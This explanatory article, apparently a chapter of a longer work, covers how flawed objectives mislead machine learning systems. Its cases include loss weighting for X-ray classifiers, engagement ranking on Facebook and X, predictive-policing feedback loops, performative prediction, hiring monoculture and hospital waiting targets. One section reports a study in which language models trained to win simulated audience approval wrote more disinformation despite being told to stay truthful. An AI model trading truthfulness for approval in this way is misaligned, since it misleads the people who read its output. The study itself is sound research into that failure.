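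The researchers also repeated the experiment with ordinary pictures, giving extra weight to cats in one collection and maple trees in another. The table shows averages over five training runs. A lower weighted loss is better. The last column compares the final decisions, with correct answers for the emphasised class counting 99 times as much as other correct answers.

| Emphasised class | Weighted loss, weights used in training | Weighted loss, weights applied afterwards | Improvement in decisions from waiting |
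|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 5.8% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 2.3% |
| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0% |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.1% |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.9% |

In every case, the network trained without the weights had a lower weighted loss after the adjustment than the network trained to minimise that loss. Decisions improved less consistently, because a better probability changes a decision only if it crosses the cut-off. For two of the diseases, they did not improve on average.

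The weights still had to enter somewhere. On pneumonia, neutral training without any adjustment did worse than training with the weights.

### Two tasks in one loss

Autor and colleagues explain the result with a model from the economics of incentives. The model treats a network as if it first learned how likely each X-ray is to show a disease and then chose what to report given that probability. A network does not literally work in two steps, but a single loss affects both how well it separates the images and what it reports about them.

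A radiologist could catch more pneumonia either by diagnosing it more readily or by becoming better at reading X-rays. In the lecture slides *Roy Models Part 2*, Autor (2026) discusses a study by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu of 3,199 US radiologists. Those who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases, which is hard to explain unless some were less skilled than others.

Giving missed cases more weight in the loss tends to make a network report the disease more readily, but it can reduce how much the network gains by telling images apart. Suppose a network sees two equally common kinds of X-ray, one with a 20% chance of pneumonia and the other with a 60% chance. Until it can tell them apart, its best estimate for both is 40%. Under unweighted log loss, learning the difference lowers the average loss by 13%. With missed cases weighted 99 to 1, the best outputs for the two kinds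 are 96% and 99%, which are so similar that learning the difference lowers the loss by only 7%.

Multiplying both weights by the same number would not solve the problem, because it would make the whole loss larger without changing the relative rewards. Engineers would normally offset the increase by taking smaller training steps.

### How far the finding applies

Autor and colleagues note that, in the incentive model, weighting can give a stronger incentive to learn than neutral training when probabilities are very high or very low. Suppose the two kinds of X-ray have a 0% and a 2% chance of pneumonia. Learning to separate them lowers the ordinary loss by 12% but the weighted loss by 32%. With weights of 99 to 1, the cut-off for reporting pneumonia is 1%, so this is also the distinction that matters most to a doctor. The incentive model therefore explains how weighting can do harm, but whether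 it does depends on which distinctions a network still has to learn.

A ratio of 99 to 1 is also extreme. The radiologists in the study that Autor discusses made decisions as if a missed case were, on average, 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. In the example with probabilities of 20% and 60%, that ratio would let the network lower its loss by 12%, almost as much as with neutral training. Weights this moderate might therefore do little damage. However, Autor and colleagues tried a common scheme that weights each disease by its rarity, and applying those weights after training improved decisions by 4%.

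Another possible explanation is that heavy weights make training depend too much on a few images. Only about 0.3% of the training X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, but with the 99-to-1 weighting they carried nearly a quarter of the total weight. Autor and colleagues reject a related statistical explanation, that unweighted estimates are more reliable, because neutral training should then have done better even without the adjustment. But their experiments measure the final predictions, so they do not separate the incentive to learn from other effects of weighting.

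This working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it covers only networks that assign an image to one of several classes. Earlier work by three of the same researchers found a much smaller effect when the only question was whether an X-ray showed pneumonia. The results do not show what would happen with a chatbot, or with an agent whose actions affect its later inputs.

Where the method applies, two hospitals that disagree about how serious a false alarm is can use the same trained network and adjust its predictions differently. A health system choosing patients for extra care could similarly train one model to predict illness and another to predict cost, then decide how much weight to give each. If it trained only the cost model, adjusting for the seriousness of different errors would not supply the missing information about illness.

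## Engagement as the objective of social media feeds

A social media company cannot ask people about every post they see, but it can record their clicks, comments and viewing time at almost no cost. Companies therefore rank posts mainly by these reactions, known as *engagement*, much as the health-care developer predicted cost because insurers already recorded it. Engagement is close to the company's own goal, because its business depends on keeping people on the platform. But it is only a proxy for whether users are glad to have seen a post, and a poor one when they react to posts they would rather not have seen.

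### How ranking works

When somebody opens a feed, software gathers candidate posts and predicts how likely that person is to react to each one in various ways. It multiplies each probability p by a weight w, which the company chooses, and adds the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of reaction, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

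The table applies the formula to two posts, using invented probabilities. Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, found the emoji weight in Facebook's internal documents. The other weights come from *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents. The summary dates the weights for reshares and comments to January 2018.

| Reaction | Weight | Friend's family photo | Angry political post |
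|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Emoji | 5 | 2% | 6% |
| Reshare | 5 | 1% | 2% |
| Comment | 15 | 1% | 5% |
| Score | | 0.50 | 1.20 |

Suppose 60% of users would say they wanted to see the photo, and only 20% would say so of the political post. The political post still ranks first by a wide margin. Comments supply 0.75 of its 1.20 points, and an insulting comment counts as much as a congratulatory one. If every reaction had a weight of 1, the photo would win by 0.24 to 0.18. The predictions are the same under both sets of weights and may be perfectly accurate, so the weights alone decide which post people see first.

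### Facebook's change of 2018

In 2017, Facebook's internal charts showed engagement declining. That December, the company quickly drew up a plan to rank posts by a new metric, "meaningful social interactions", which it launched in early 2018, according to CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Gizmodo recounts that Mark Zuckerberg publicly explained the metric as a way to prioritize personal connections. Facebook could have had both motives, but only the decline in engagement was easy to measure.

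Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, KEYT reports. People cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and Facebook used the answers to adjust how much weight it gave different relationships. But the survey could show that people value comments from friends without testing whether they want a feed full of posts chosen to provoke comments.

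Facebook gave all five original emoji reactions, including the angry face, the same weight. Nieman Lab (2021) explains that Facebook took an emoji as a sign of a stronger emotional impression than a like. Canal Meio points out that a violent image could therefore rise in the ranking by making many people angry.

In a 2018 memo to a senior Facebook official, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote that the change seemed to reward divisive material, and he later described pressure on his staff to "make bad content". A year later, Facebook's researchers reported that political parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India felt forced to make their messages more negative. Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, includes both accounts and adds that Zuckerberg hesitated over proposed fixes because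 they might reduce engagement.

These complaints fit Goodhart's original remark, since publishers and parties changed their behaviour once the metric determined their audience. They are weaker evidence of how much the change altered Facebook as a whole, because the leaked documents are fragmentary and nobody outside the company could compare the new feed with what would have happened under the old one. Fox Business reported that Facebook defended the change and argued that partisan divisions had older causes. A spokesman also said the company had tested several versions before the launch.

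Facebook later revised the weights. Starting in spring 2020, it gave less credit to some health and civic posts, and by that September an emoji was worth between 0 and 2 points. It eventually set the angry reaction to zero, and engagement did not fall, according to *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a short note on the reporting by Merril and Oremus. If so, the extra weight on anger had not served the company's own objective. The revision would not have changed the order in the example above. If every emoji on the political post were an angry face, its score would fall from 1.20 to 0.90, still well ahead of the photo, because the comments would still count.

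### Do people want what they react to?

The case for engagement is that actions reveal what people want more reliably than surveys do. Economists distinguish *revealed preferences*, which are inferred from behaviour, from *stated preferences*, which people report. Someone may tell a film service that he wants documentaries and then watch comedies every evening, so a service that relied on his answer would recommend the wrong films. Companies also have far more data on behaviour, because few users answer surveys.

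People's own choices also explain some of what critics blame on algorithms. Studies found that many viewers of extreme political channels on YouTube arrived through subscriptions or links from other sites, although researchers had earlier suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers there.

Milli and colleagues designed a test that takes these choices into account. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each, one with the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and one with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants then judged the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

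Tweets chosen for engagement expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). They also made readers feel worse about the opposing side (−0.17). Among political tweets alone, expressed anger rose by 0.75. If the values followed a bell curve, an increase of 0.24 standard deviations would move an average tweet to about the 59th percentile.

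Participants slightly preferred the engagement tweets overall, by 0.06, which gives the platforms' argument some support. But they liked the political tweets in the engagement set less than those in the chronological set, by 0.18. Twitter's internal tests had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so for political tweets, the preferences people reported conflicted with those their behavior suggested.

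What people say they want can also be a flawed objective. Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person rated highest out of about 20. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement timeline. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A platform that followed these preferences might show people a more pleasant feed and fewer opposing views. Choosing the less hostile tweet whenever two had equal ratings largely avoided the problem. Because each timeline was drawn from only about 20 tweets, the experiment cannot show what a platform could do with its full supply, which might include more civil tweets from the other side.

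### Switching the algorithm off and on

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) tested whether removing engagement ranking from Facebook and Instagram feeds would reduce political hostility. During the 2020 US election, working with Meta, which owns both platforms, they assigned some consenting users to a chronological feed and left others with the usual one. After up to three months, they found no significant effect on *affective polarisation*, meaning how much people dislike those who support the other party.

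People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Engagement ranking had therefore been keeping some untrustworthy material out of people's feeds.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching between feeds in both directions on X, formerly Twitter. They paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, and switching it off had no significant effect on their political attitudes.

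People switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more than those who stayed with the chronological feed. The switch also made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off affected polarisation or party loyalty.

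Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Switching the algorithmic feed on led people to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not. This could explain why switching an algorithm off has so little effect, on Meta's platforms as well as on X. Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen a chronological feed differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

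The experiment tested X's algorithm as a whole, so it did not isolate the effect of ranking for engagement. Posts in the algorithmic feed had on average nearly five times as many likes, as engagement ranking would produce. But the feed also showed fewer posts from news organisations and more from conservative accounts, and Gauthier and colleagues caution that such effects may depend on the preferences of a platform's owner.

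### Moving hostile posts

Researchers can also leave the ranking in place and move only the posts they suspect of doing harm. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did this with a browser extension that reordered X feeds as people opened them, without the company's cooperation. The ten-day study involved 1,256 Americans during the 2024 presidential campaign, and its first three days served as a baseline.

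The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) reports an experiment on social media feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. One group saw flagged posts much lower in the feed, another saw extra ones at random positions, and each had its own control group. People who saw 91% fewer flagged posts rated the other party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw 23% more rated them 2.5 degrees colder. Each shift is about as large as three years of change in these ratings in the United States.

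People also reported less anger and sadness while reading the calmer feed, but not in the survey afterwards. The study did not test whether the change in warmth lasted beyond that survey. The estimates are imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for the calmer feed runs from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

The study is better evidence that hostile posts polarise people than that engagement ranking promotes them. Political posts attracted more reactions than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. Moving hostile posts within the feed did not significantly change how long people stayed or how often they reshared posts, so a platform might be able to demote them without losing much engagement.

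### Why the findings can all be true

| Study | Platform | What changed | Duration | Effect on feelings about opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Twitter | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order | One sitting | Colder after reading |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, Instagram | Algorithm switched off | Up to three months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | Algorithm switched on or off | Seven weeks | None detected |
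| Piccardi and colleagues | X | Hostile posts moved down or up | One week | Warmer or colder |

Milli and colleagues asked how people felt after each tweet, while Guess and colleagues asked about their general attitudes weeks or months later. A feed can irritate people every day without measurably changing those attitudes. The anger faded in the reranking experiment, which suggests that some effects are brief.

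The interventions also differed. A chronological feed still includes hostile posts from the accounts a person follows. On Meta's platforms, it also added political and untrustworthy content while removing some incivility, and these changes could have offset one another. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the hostile posts and left the rest of the feed alone. Stanford University (2025) reports that they consider chronological feeds a blunt instrument by comparison.

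Some attitudes also change more easily than others. In the X experiment, opinions on current issues shifted within weeks while party loyalty did not, so a study that measured only loyalty would have missed the effect. All four studies changed what individual participants saw while everyone else kept posting as before, so none could measure how a feed affects what people choose to write, which is what the political parties complained about in 2019.

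### What courts have decided

Lawsuits against the platforms concern a different harm, compulsive use by young people. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Her lawyers blamed features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. US law protects platforms from liability for what users post, so the jurors had to disregard the content she saw (Hindustan Times, *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*). They considered how the companies structured their feeds and kept users engaged (The Indian Express, *Social media addiction trial*, 2026).

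Meta argued that her difficulties had other causes, including a turbulent home life. The jury did not have to rule those out, because the law required only that the companies' negligence be a "substantial factor" in the harm. The verdict therefore concerns one person and a group of design features. It does not isolate the effect of ranking by engagement or show how often such harm occurs.

In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July. In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every US state and territory, and to change Instagram and Facebook (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026). The companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people. Settlements do not decide whether they did, but about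 9,800 personal injury cases are still pending (Morris, *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*).

### Surveys and bridging

A platform can keep its ranking formula and add a term for what users say they value. It surveys a small sample, trains a model to predict the answers, and gives the prediction a weight. In the earlier example, 60% of users wanted to see the photo and 20% the political post. With a weight of 2, the photo scores 0.50 + 1.20 = 1.70 and the political post 1.20 + 0.40 = 1.60, so the order reverses. With a weight of 1, the political post would still rank first, by 1.40 to 1.10. The formula doesn't determine how much engagement to give up, so the company would still have to decide that.

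*Bridging-based ranking* favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. One simple version multiplies the approval rates of two groups, such as political parties. A post approved by 90% of one party and 10% of the other scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while a post approved by 40% of each scores 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Ranking by average approval would put the first post ahead, by 50% to 40%. With multiplication, a post cannot do well by pleasing only one side, which addresses the weakness that Milli and colleagues found in stated preferences.

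*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. A browser extension changed the feeds of 9,386 Americans for up to six months around the 2024 election. Two of the rankings moved bridging posts up, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. The fourth added posts that challenged political stereotypes, and the fifth added news from credible outlets.

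Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. The effect on the combined measure of polarisation was only 0.03 standard deviations. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that such rankings need not conflict with a business that depends on engagement.

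The changes in use were small, but users reported slightly worse experiences, and their well-being did not improve. Only two rankings reduced polarisation significantly on their own, the one that also demoted toxic posts and the one that added news, so the evidence for bridging alone is weaker than the combined result suggests. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones. The effect might be larger if a platform changed its ranking everywhere.

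### Training language models to win an audience

Engagement can also become the objective of the system that writes the posts. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write social media posts about news articles. For each article, the model wrote two versions, and another language model, playing 20 users with different profiles, chose the version each user preferred. Training then made the model more likely to write posts like the winners. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the users' comments. Designers train chatbots on human approval in much the same way, but with human evaluators instead of simulated users.

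With the second method, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained model 57.5% of the time. The share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, despite instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou report this as a 188.6% increase, which is correct but sounds more dramatic than about 31 extra posts per 1,000. They found smaller increases in misleading sales pitches and populist election messages when they trained models for those tasks. They called the pattern "Moloch's Bargain", meaning that good behaviour is sacrificed for competitive success.

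Llama's posts also became more popular, winning 52.4% of the time, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour became more common for both models but stayed below 2%. Competing for an audience therefore did not always increase disinformation, and two models are too few to show which result is typical.

The simulated users chose between two posts, whereas real users scroll past most of what they see and react for many reasons. El and Zou tested one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. They did not test the social media posts this way, so the experiment shows that training for an audience's preference can produce more falsehoods, but not that those falsehoods would get more engagement from real users.

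## Why wide use makes a faulty objective more harmful

A faulty objective does more harm when it governs more decisions, and the harm can grow faster than the number of decisions. If one employer screens job applicants badly, the people it wrongly rejects can apply elsewhere, and the employer may notice that its rivals hire better staff. Both protections weaken when most employers use the same screening program. A widely used system can also change the behaviour of the people it assesses and the data that engineers use to judge it.

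### Records that follow the patrols

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 11 crimes in the first and 10 in the second. Each day a single patrol goes to the district with more recorded crimes, finds one crime there and records it. The patrol therefore goes to the first district every day, and after 100 days police have recorded 111 crimes there and still only 10 in the second. The initial difference could have been chance, but the first district now seems to have about eleven times as much crime. Nobody falsified a record, and anyone who predicted that the next recorded crime would be in the first district was right every day.

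In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac looked for this problem in drug-crime records from Oakland, California. They ran the records through the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime-forecasting software, and noted which parts of the city it would have flagged for extra policing on each day of 2011. They estimated where people actually used drugs by combining a national health survey with data on who lived in each area.

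Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but arrests were about 200 times more common around two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. This disparity arose without feedback, because the original records were already skewed. Lum and Isaac then added feedback by assuming that police would record 20% more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them. Over the simulated year, the gap in predicted crime between the targeted areas and the rest kept growing.

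The study shows what the algorithm would do with badly skewed records, but the 20% increase was an assumption, and Motherboard reported that Oakland's police turned the software down. Drug crime is also an unfavourable test because it mostly enters the records when police find it. Los Angeles used PredPol to forecast property crime, which victims can report themselves.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) worked out the mathematics of the loop in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In their model, a district with 60% of the records has a 60% chance of getting the patrol, rather than always getting it. Choosing the district is like drawing a ball from an urn that holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district. The patrol visits the district whose colour comes up, and if it finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

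If both districts have the same crime rate, the first district's share of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the starting records. With 11 and 10 records, the share averages 52%, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so it could easily settle at 40% or 65%. This imbalance is much milder than 111 to 10, but more data does not correct it, because new records come from the places where patrols are sent.

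A small real difference in crime between districts makes the outcome more extreme. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the second district eventually gets all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues think patrols should be proportional to crime, which would give the second district 52% of them.

Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop, because people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug crime. Estimated drug use would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the busier district. When the simulation counted only crimes found by police, that district ended up with every patrol. If residents' reports have equal weight, the researchers' formula gives it about 60%, which is close to the justified share.

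Ensign and colleagues also found a way to correct the records. Suppose the police visit one district on 90 days and the other on 10, and find one crime each day. Discarding 90% of the first district's records and 10% of the second's leaves nine records for each. In simulations, this brought forecasts back to roughly the correct rates. However, the calculations assume that police find crimes, and residents report them, in proportion to how much crime there is. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence against that assumption, and the correction might not work if it is false.

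### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A prediction is *performative* if making it affects the outcome it is about, sometimes by making the prediction come true. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. Traffic forecasts can fail in the same way, because drivers avoid a road they expect to be congested.

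Suppose 5% of borrowers would default if lenders charged everyone a basic interest rate. Lenders charge more when they expect more defaults, and the higher payments push more people into default, so that

actual default rate = 5% + half the predicted rate

A prediction of 5% leads to a default rate of 7.5%. If engineers retrain the model on that result, it predicts 7.5%, and the actual rate rises to 8.75%. Further retraining brings both figures to 10%. The prediction is then correct, but twice as many people default as would have at the basic interest rate. If only one lender in twenty used the model, most borrowers could get the basic rate elsewhere, and the prediction would change few outcomes.

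*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that social events can always be predicted accurately, however strongly the predictions affect them, and showed that these accurate predictions are often undesirable. Comparing the loan model's predictions with outcomes would therefore not reveal its problem, just as it did not for the health-care program that predicted costs accurately.

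*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes performative risk, which measures how well a model performs on the data that its own use produces. This is a better test of accuracy, but the loan model at 10% would pass it too, so someone also has to ask what would have happened without the prediction.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) cautions that performative prediction is not just another name for Goodhart's law. The loan example supports this, since the borrowers are not trying to influence a measure but default because they have to pay more.

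### Adapting to the rule

In other cases, people do change their behaviour to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2015) models this as a game. One player, the Jury, announces a rule for classifying people. The other, the Contestant, can then spend money or effort to change the features the rule uses.

Suppose a university wants to give a scholarship to everyone with a true score of at least 70. The scholarship is worth 10 units to an applicant, and each point added to their measured score costs 1 unit in coaching that teaches nothing useful. If the cut-off is 70, anyone with a true score between 60 and 70 will pay to reach it. The university can raise the cut-off to 80, which again selects people with true scores above 70. But someone with a true score of 72 now has to spend 8 units on coaching to get a scholarship they already deserved. An applicant with a true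 score of 75 who lives far from a coach and pays 3 units per point would have to spend 15, which is more than the scholarship is worth, so they miss out.

Here the university knows exactly what coaching costs most people. Hardt and colleagues proved that when costs follow no simple pattern, finding a nearly optimal rule can be computationally intractable even if the Jury knows everyone's correct classification. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) found that even finding a rule that no small change would improve can be hard.

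Some adaptation is welcome, since a borrower who pays off debts to improve a credit score also becomes a safer borrower. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, distinguish gaming, which raises one score a lot and leaves the others unchanged, from genuine improvement, which raises every score by a smaller amount.

A single shared measure can encourage gaming. Suppose a month spent practising one employer's test adds 10 points to that score, while a month spent learning job skills adds 4 points on every employer's test. If all employers use the same test, practice adds 10 points and learning skills adds only 4. If five employers use different tests, learning skills adds 20 points in total and practice still adds 10. If the employers instead share a single score that averages the five tests, learning skills raises it by 4 points and practice by 2. Hedden and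 Raghavan warn that using different tests does not remove the temptation, because someone who cares mainly about one job can still game that employer's test.

### The same mistake everywhere

Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses 10% of the people who would repay a loan. If their mistakes are independent, all five refuse only one such person in 100,000. If they use the same model, they all refuse one in ten. The lenders are equally accurate in both cases, but when they share a model, an applicant wrongly refused by one can't get a loan from the others. Researchers call this dependence on one model *algorithmic monoculture*.

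Sharing a model can also lower the overall quality of decisions, even if the model is more accurate than what it replaced. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for two firms that each hire one person, one after the other in random order.

In a small example of how this can happen, one of three job candidates is outstanding and the other two are equally ordinary. A firm's own recruiters rank the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, and an algorithm does so 70% of the time. When either gets it wrong, the outstanding candidate is equally likely to come second or third.

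| Method | Chance that one of the firms hires the outstanding candidate |
|---|---|
| Each firm uses its own recruiters | 88% |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 85% |

If both firms use the algorithm and it ranks the outstanding candidate third, both miss out, whereas separate recruiters give the second firm another chance to hire a candidate the first overlooked. Yet each firm improves its own chances by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both choose it and end up worse off than if both had used recruiters. An algorithm that was right more than 76% of the time would do better than the recruiters even if both firms used it, so the harm depends on how much accuracy the shared model adds.

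*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4 million real applications to 156 employers, all of which used screening software from the company pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and a model scores how closely their play resembles that of employees already in the role. Different positions can share a model, and 42 of the models screened applicants for more than one employer. Pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for 330 days, so one poor performance can count against someone at several employers.

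Among people who applied to ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten. If it had rejected people independently for each position at the average rate of 41.8%, about 1 in 6,000 would have been rejected from all ten. Some of that gap could reflect real differences between applicants, because even employers who judge separately will tend to reject the same weak candidates.

Bommasani and colleagues compared their result with an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms, and found no such excess in that study. But its applicants were fictitious, and its designers tried to make their résumés equally appealing, so differences in ability would not have caused any excess. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the 4% comes from shared error.

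Using models from different suppliers may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that commercial systems for images, speech and text also tended to fail the same people.

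Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if each firm had picked independently at random. Some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that missing out on interviews matters less than missing out on jobs. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be out of work whether or not employers share a model. Once one firm hires its first choice, its runner-up can become the next firm's first choice. They add that discrimination is easier to find in one algorithm than in the interaction of many.

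Kim and colleagues found some support for this view when they simulated a market with a fixed number of jobs. Applicants who got jobs liked them better when all firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants could choose among several offers. But firms hired fewer of the best applicants than they did with more varied models. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also found a limit on how much total welfare a hiring market can lose, and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk in the markets it modelled.

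The reply holds only if the number of places is fixed. A bank does not have a set number of loans to give out, so if it wrongly refuses someone, it may make one fewer loan. The calculation with five lenders therefore still applies to lending.

### Mistakes that nobody sees

A lender finds out when somebody it approved fails to repay, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its records show only its mistaken approvals. Ensign and colleagues point out that hiring programs likewise get feedback only on the people employers hire, and programs that predict reoffending get it only on the prisoners courts release.

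Combining data from many users can also hide a problem. US regulators' rule of thumb is that a group's selection rate deserves scrutiny if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Across all the positions Bommasani and colleagues studied, the selection rates were 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, a difference small enough to pass this test easily. When they checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

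Correction can then depend on public pressure rather than the system's own data. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports that Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020 after years of local resistance. Santa Cruz banned predictive policing in June 2020, and Oakland banned it in January 2021.

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) criticize programs that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions based on that prediction, such as software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. They call this "predictive optimization". Among their objections are that an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision, that the measured outcome often differs from the one people care about, and that those affected have little chance to contest the result. They argue that such a program should be treated as illegitimate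 unless its developer shows how it avoids these flaws.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and other sources for the 2024 journal version of their paper. In it, they argue that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms", meaning that it does not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that its sellers promise.

One objection is that some of these flaws are easier to repair than the argument suggests. In the health-care case, changing the label removed most of the measured gap in illness. Another is that institutions still have to decide whom to release, hire or treat, so rejecting a program means relying on another method, which may have the same flaws. The argument is a better reason to demand evidence about such programs than to expect all of them to do harm.

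The four researchers later joined a much larger group to write a paper on prediction and intervention in social systems (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). The paper treats such programs as interventions. On that view, correct predictions are not enough, and the main test is whether people fare better when an institution uses the program.

### A distorted target that may have saved lives

That test gave a surprising result when applied to a waiting-time target for English hospitals. From 2004, emergency departments had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. The government later lowered the percentage to 95%. Hospitals faced financial penalties for missing the target, and managers could lose their jobs, according to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*.

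Admitting a patient stopped the clock, so a doctor who was running out of time could meet the target by admitting someone who might not have needed a bed. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated the target's effects from how departures clustered around the four-hour limit. They found that it led doctors to admit more patients and give more treatment. It also shortened affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes, and their mortality fell by 14%.

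The extra admissions could have saved some of those lives. But mortality fell most among the patient groups whose waits fell most, not those with the largest rise in admissions. The researchers take this as strong evidence that shorter waits were responsible, though they acknowledge in an article for VoxEU that the comparison between groups does not prove it. A later study of more than 5 million patients in England also linked longer waits to higher mortality. It found one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after they arrived, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission face increased mortality risk*.

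The target was useful despite the gaming because the most direct way to meet it, treating people sooner, was also good for patients. An unnecessary admission wastes money and a bed, but the patient still receives care. In the two-district example, by contrast, sending more patrols to the first district doesn't show whether it has more crime.

Official death records also gave researchers a measure of success that didn't depend on the target, so they could check whether patients were better off. If hospitals had met the target by sending seriously ill people home, the same records could have shown it. The target also allowed exceptions for 2%, and later 5%, of patients, so doctors could keep some people who needed longer. A rule with no exceptions would have put more pressure on doctors to make a bad decision in the hardest cases.

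### Compared with human judgement

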